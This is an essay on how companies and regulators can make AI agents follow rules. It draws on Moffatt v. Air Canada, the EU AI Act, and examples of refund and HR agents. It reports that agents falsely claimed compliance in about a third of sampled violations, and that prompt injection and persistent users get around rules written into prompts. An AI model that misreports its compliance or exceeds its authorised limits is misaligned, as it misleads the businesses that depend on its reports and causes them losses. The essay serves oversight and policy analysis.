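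In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

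Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show how a court would treat a language model in particular. The legal standard was reasonable care, not perfection. Rivers found that the airline had not met it, but did not say how much testing would have been enough. A company that kept test records and regularly corrected known errors would presumably be in a better position than one that could only point to a line in its system prompt.

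Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that laptops of any price can be refunded without a manager's approval, and the customer buys one for that reason. The payment program will later block the $620 refund, but under similar reasoning the shop might have to compensate the customer. Someone who already owned the laptop would have a weaker case, because Moffatt had to show reliance on the chatbot's answer and a resulting loss. A shop that wants to control promises as tightly as payments needs to check the agent's replies too, or answer refund questions with fixed templates.

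### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets requirements that apply before anyone complains. Its detailed technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These systems probably include an HR agent that processes dismissals, like the one in the university test, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

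These requirements don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses like those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate. For some of those products, the Commission can limit particular requirements where the other laws protect people at least as well.

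Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A new model version or a rewritten prompt can affect which rules an agent follows, so it could matter a lot whether either counts as a significant change.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers risk management, requires providers to bring the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights down to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those they can't eliminate. They must also give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

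This order matters for written rules. Before an HR agent records a dismissal, a program can check whether the HR director's authorisation is on file. A provider that relied only on a sentence in the handbook would therefore struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible. No court can have tested this interpretation yet, because the requirement doesn't apply until 2027.

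Article 9 also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The word "probabilistic" suggests that lawmakers expected a measured failure rate, not a guarantee. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from choosing one after seeing the results. But the article doesn't specify a rate, a number of trials, or whether to count individual rules or whole tasks.

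The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors. They must also withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, which seems to include prompt injection. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the tested and expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. A provider that knew its agent lost rules during compaction, or followed fewer of them in long sessions, would arguably have to disclose this.

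A vendor whose general-purpose agent becomes part of someone else's high-risk system may also have duties. Under the amended Article 25 on EUR-Lex, the original provider has to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

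The EU uses stronger wording for one group of harms. From 2 December 2026, an amendment bans AI systems built to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output without significant modification, if they lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The law still doesn't require providers to prove that the output is impossible. But a provider whose only safeguard was a line in the system prompt would have a weak defence, because the evidence shows that users who persistently try to get around such lines often succeed.

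### Are written rules enough when little is at stake?

The best case for relying on written rules and testing is that companies have never aimed for zero violations. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes the usual aim as getting as much useful work as possible from automated systems while keeping the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly recommends products in 1% of its 500,000 chats a year, and each lapse costs the shop 20 cents in lost goodwill. The lapses cost $1,000 a year in total, so a $20,000 checking system isn't worth buying.

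Enforcement can also interfere with useful work. In the prompt-injection test of FORGE, it reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter when nobody was attacking. Written rules also cover situations that no programmer foresaw, and Anthropic recommends rule files for things like coding conventions and team norms.

Kaptein and colleagues nevertheless reject prompting as a form of enforcement, because nothing in a prompt stops an action that the agent decides to take. By the same cost calculation, if the agent breaks the refund limit in 0.1% of 200,000 requests a year, and each forbidden refund costs the shop $300, the shop loses $60,000 a year. Adding a few lines to the payment program to check the limit would cost much less. The average loss could also exceed $300, because without that check, an agent that can wrongly pay $620 could also pay $62,000.

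Outside enforcement may not be enough either. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak data, even though each permission may be reasonable by itself. They propose judging each action in light of the agent's earlier ones, as FORGE does. Their paper presents no experiments, and at least two of them work with a company, Kyvvu, so the paper is better evidence of a gap in ordinary permissions than of how well their solution works.

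Both positions seem right, but about different rules. A missing case number does little harm and the shop can supply it later, so a written rule and occasional tests are enough. Money paid to a fraudster may be gone for good, and a program can easily check the amount, so it makes sense to enforce that limit in code. Mistakes that look reversible but go unnoticed are harder to handle. Agents falsely claimed compliance in about a third of the violations that Lee and colleagues sampled, so a shop can't rely on its agent to report errors. The shop needs to keep its own records and have someone review them.

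### The comparison with human staff

Human staff also break rules, and companies have long relied on written handbooks for them. If an audit of the same kinds of request showed that clerks paid 1% of forbidden refunds and the agent paid 0.1%, the agent would be a clear improvement, even without a guarantee. But the shop would also need to know how the agent's failures are distributed, because the pattern may be very different from the clerks'.

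Suppose 40 clerks equally share 3,800 refund requests above $500 each week, and each clerk independently has a 1% chance per week of misreading the policy and approving everything. The shop would pay an average of 38 forbidden refunds a week. If one agent handles all the requests and has the same 1% chance of making this mistake, perhaps after a model update, the average is still 38, but the agent pays none in 99 weeks out of 100 and all 3,800 in the other. For the clerks to pay even a quarter of that, at least ten would have to misread the policy in the same week, and the chance of this is less than 1 in 100 billion.

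Real failures are less extreme. Clerks share training and sometimes bonus schemes, so they can all make the same mistake, and an agent seldom goes from perfect compliance to none. But every copy of the agent has the same weights and usually the same prompt, which makes shared failures much more likely than among clerks. The similarity also has advantages, because a corrected prompt takes effect in every new chat at once and testing one copy is informative about all the others, which is much less true of clerks.

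Shared failures are more dangerous at scale. Each clerk in this example handles 95 requests a week, so a fraudster who fools one has limited time before a supervisor notices, but a phrase that fools the agent could work in hundreds of chats within an hour. The shop can reduce this risk with a software limit on the agent's total refunds per hour, which would help even if the per-order limit failed.

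Having a person approve each action brings back some human judgment, but reviewing 200,000 requests a year at three minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers given too much text and too little time may approve actions without properly checking them. They also note that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. Approval is more useful when software selects the cases that need it and shows the reviewer the relevant facts, such as the order's total and any earlier refunds.

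Accountability also differs between a clerk and a model, though mostly inside the company. A clerk who knowingly pays a forbidden refund could be fired, and that risk deters others. The shop can replace a model or rewrite its prompt, but it can't deter the model in the same way. The difference is smaller for customers, since the company in Moffatt's case was responsible for what its chatbot told the customer. The shop's ability to recover its losses from the vendor depends largely on their contract, so the shop has a reason to have the vendor's compliance claims written into it.

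Companies also don't rely on handbooks alone to control their staff. Many tills require a manager's code for a large refund, and many businesses require two people to approve a large payment. Companies use these controls because people make mistakes and sometimes cheat. Human rule-breaking is therefore a reason to keep such controls when an agent takes over the work.

### What regulators can reasonably require

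A regulator can require vendors to say how they enforce each important rule and to provide the evidence that kind of claim needs. This would also make advertisements easier to police, because an inspector can check a claim such as "blocked by software". A regulator can't usefully require that a rule in a prompt never fail, because no vendor could prove it. Such a requirement would either rule out language models or encourage vendors to sign assurances they can't support.

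Where a violation would be serious and a program can detect it, as with spending limits and required signatures, a regulator can reasonably require enforcement outside the model. The requirement should specify the outcome rather than a particular tool, and it should cover the records the program relies on.

For rules about meaning, such as a ban on misleading advice, the regulator can require a measured violation rate, with the threshold set before testing and the test conditions published with the result. The tests should be repeated when conditions change, for example when there is a new model version or a change in the software that summarises long sessions. Logs of real use would show whether the tested rate still holds. David C recommends also recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it.

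Some rules are too important to break and too vague for a program to check. For example, a company might want a chatbot to advise patients about their medicines without ever leaving out a dangerous interaction. More testing can lower the estimated risk, and a pharmacist can review the replies, but neither makes a harmful omission impossible. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C writes, the system may not be a good use for a language model.
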